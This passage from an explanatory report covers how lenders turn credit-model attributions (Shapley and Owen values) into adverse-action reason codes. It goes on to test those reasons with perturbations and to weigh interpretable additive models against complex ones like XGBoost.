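Each value of $v(S)$ then takes one run of the model instead of an average over many people, so ten feature groups require only 1,024 runs. Nair and colleagues show that the reasons are easy to find when a model adds up its features, but that even a linear model needs a rule like this once its features interact. The weakness is that the reasons depend on one profile. If the reference applicant was approved with a loan-to-value ratio of 95%, that ratio could never be a reason for refusing another applicant with the same ratio.

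Some companies used to fit a simple linear model to the complex model's predictions and then explain the simple one. FinRegLab says lenders should not use this method for notices because the simple model cannot accurately measure how much each feature mattered.

Software is another source of error at this stage. Many lenders rely on open-source programs that change often, and FinRegLab warns that an upgrade can make earlier results impossible to reproduce. A lender that didn't record its version and settings might be unable to show a year later how it arrived at the reasons it gave an applicant. Only a few of the banks include the choice of explanation tool in their formal model checks.

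### Combining features into reasons

The lender then assigns each feature to a reason code and adds up the attributions for each code. In FinRegLab's example, the four largest attributions are 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15, and all four concern late card payments, counted over 30 or 90 days and for two types of card. A notice based on the separate features would give four versions of one reason. The totals by code are 0.7 for late card payments, 0.2 for heavy use of available credit, and 0.1 each for unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy, so a notice based on these totals also tells the applicant about the last three problems.

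FinRegLab is only partly right that the addition is valid because Shapley values keep their meaning when summed. The sums still account for the whole gap in the score, but a code's share can depend on how many columns the lender uses to record the same facts. The 90-day counts in the example presumably include the late payments from the last 30 days, much like the overlapping columns that changed the result for Chen, Chen and Ye. Group Shapley values would avoid this problem. Owen values, which FinRegLab reports some lenders have begun to use to deal with similar features, would also avoid it if the lender's groups matched its reason codes.

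Choosing the groups takes judgment. Some lenders start from how the developers built the features, so the average, minimum and maximum card balance might share a code. Some then look for correlated features, but FinRegLab stresses that correlation alone does not justify combining them. Income and loan size are correlated, for example, but an applicant would check them against different documents. Some lenders avoid using the debt-to-income ratio as a feature because the debt figure may come from a credit bureau and the income figure from tax records or bank statements.

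A reason code can also give the wrong direction for a feature's effect. Models often predict higher risk for people who use very little of their credit than for those who use a moderate amount. "Credit usage too high" would then be false for an applicant whose low use raised the predicted risk. Lenders look for such patterns by plotting the prediction, or the attributions, against each feature's values.

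If a phrase gives the wrong direction for some values of a feature, the lender can write separate phrases for high and low values, or it can force the model to treat higher values as always better or always worse. Forcing the model makes the phrase true, but FinRegLab warns that it could make the predictions less accurate. The law does not require the lender to state a direction, but without one the applicant would have to guess whether the value was too high or too low.

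### Ranking reasons and writing the notice

To rank the reasons, the lender sorts the totals and takes the top four or five. Nora's correct attributions were 6 points for card debt, 4 for the loan-to-value ratio and −1 for savings, so she had only two reasons. A program that always prints three would add savings, which counted in her favor. The lender should therefore set a minimum attribution as well as a maximum number of reasons. It also needs a rule for near ties, because their order can change when it retrains the model.

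The wording of an explanation affects what people do next. FinRegLab gives the example of "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans", which would help somebody who has never missed a mortgage payment spot an error. But another reader might start to pay the mortgage before every other debt, even though late payments on a car loan would hurt the score just as much. Some lenders therefore prefer "recent delinquencies on credit accounts". Others replace "high credit utilization" with "You are using too much of your available credit".

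Few lenders appear to test these phrases on customers. Some have asked the CFPB to expand its decades-old list of sample reasons, while others fear that a longer list would discourage lenders from using new kinds of data. A lender can at least tell applicants where each figure came from and whom to contact about a mistake.

### Testing the reasons

FinRegLab suggests adapting the perturbation test of Blattner and colleagues to whole reasons. The lender takes one of the reasons given to a refused applicant and replaces the values of all the features behind it with those of a randomly chosen good applicant. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should drop down the list. The lender repeats this with several good applicants to measure the average improvement, then does the same for reasons left out of the notice. Replacing the values behind those reasons should improve the score by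 less.

Replacing a group's features together keeps them consistent with each other, so an applicant does not end up with more late payments in the last 30 days than in the last 90. The replaced features can still be inconsistent with features in other groups.

Nora's case shows why the test needs both conditions. Her notice wrongly gave savings as the main reason. Suppose the tester replaces her savings of $12,000 with a good applicant's $20,000. Her predicted risk falls from 12% to 10%, so the first condition holds even though the reason is wrong. But the software still shows 6 points for savings, because that figure is actually for her card debt. Savings stays at the top of the list, so the second condition isn't met and the notice correctly fails the test.

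The test would miss the error if the tester used the lender's faulty table to find the savings column. The program would then change her card debt instead, the predicted risk would fall, the reason would disappear, and the labels would seem correct. Testers therefore need to work from the original data, not from the labels they are checking.

A correct ranking can fail the comparison with lower-ranked reasons. The applicant in an earlier example had a loan-to-value ratio of 90%, had used 70% of the available card credit and had missed two payments. Compared with approved applicants, the attributions were 0.95 for missed payments, 0.88 for the ratio and 0.80 for card use. FinRegLab's test instead takes replacement values from the best applicants. If they have an average ratio of 40%, use 5% of their card credit and have missed no payments, the improvements are 1.0 for missed payments, 2.0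 for the ratio and 1.3 for card use. Missed payments, the first reason on the notice, now looks like the least important, although both calculations are correct.

The lender can remove this conflict by drawing replacements from the same population it used for the attributions. In a model without interactions, the average improvement then equals the marginal Shapley value. The test can still catch faulty labels and codes, but it can no longer help the lender choose between marginal and conditional values. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test does not provide perfect ground truth.

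Once a model is in use, some lenders track how often each reason appears. A sudden rise in one reason may mean that different people are applying, the model is behaving differently, or somebody has changed a setting. Other lenders check whether similar applicants receive similar reasons.

### Models simple enough to read

A lender could avoid several of these steps by using a model that needs no separate attribution method. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation cannot match a complicated model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be equivalent to the model, and the lender could have used it from the start.

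That argument works well against the linear stand-ins that FinRegLab rejects, but less well against exact Shapley values, which correctly divide one prediction according to a stated rule and do not try to imitate the model. But Shapley values leave out so much that very different models can have the same attributions, so Rudin's broader point that the reader can't recover the model from its explanation still holds.

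A readable model need not be a points scorecard. An additive model gives each feature a curve instead of a fixed weight, and may include a few pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

The lender can plot every $f_j$ and show an underwriter how much a 90% loan-to-value ratio adds to the model's score. Boosted trees can take this form too. If each tree is limited to one split, no tree can combine two features, and the model is a sum of single-feature functions. If each tree is limited to two successive splits, the model can include interactions between pairs of features but not among three or more. FinRegLab says that some lenders rely mainly on such constraints.

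If the model has no pairwise terms, a feature's marginal Shapley value in log-odds is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average over the comparison population. The lender can calculate this without sampling and apply the methods in the official commentary directly. If the model includes pairwise terms, the lender still has to decide how to divide each joint effect between the two features.

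Even with the simplest model, the lender must choose a comparison population, write accurate phrases and decide how to treat correlated features. Kim and Shin's logistic regression and Scott's survival model were both easy to read, yet each had a coefficient with an unexpected sign.

The loss in accuracy from using a simpler model seems to vary from almost nothing to a lot. In the studies described earlier, the gap in AUC between logistic regression and XGBoost ranged from 0.004 to 0.17. The gap was 0.05 in the credit card data of Blattner and colleagues, but their complex model also had far more features, so part of the gain may have come from the extra features.

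These comparisons probably overstate the accuracy lost by using a readable model, because an additive model with curves can fit patterns that an ordinary logistic regression misses. In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a public competition with data on home-equity credit lines. A team that included Rudin entered a model built from small additive parts and reported accuracy comparable to black-box models. One dataset isn't conclusive, but home-equity credit lines are more like mortgages than credit cards are.

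Lenders that use complex models reply that accuracy also matters to borrowers. About a quarter of US adults have little or no conventional credit history, according to FinRegLab, and traditional models often predict their risk poorly. A more flexible model that uses bank account data might identify those who would repay, and they would benefit more from approval than from a clear explanation of a refusal. This argument is strongest when the gain in accuracy comes from the flexible model itself, but some of it may come from the new data, which an interpretable model can also use. In the study that fed daily credit behavior into a logistic regression, the regression matched XGBoost.

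Some banks already require developers to build a simpler model for comparison, and much of their validation examines whether the complex model's benefits justify its use. That seems a sensible rule for mortgages, provided the bank also counts the difficulty of explaining the complex model against it. In the Norwegian data, XGBoost's AUC was only 0.02 above that of logistic regression, and the test set had too few defaults to show that the difference was real. A gain that small and uncertain would give a lender little reason to accept explanations that change with the attribution method.
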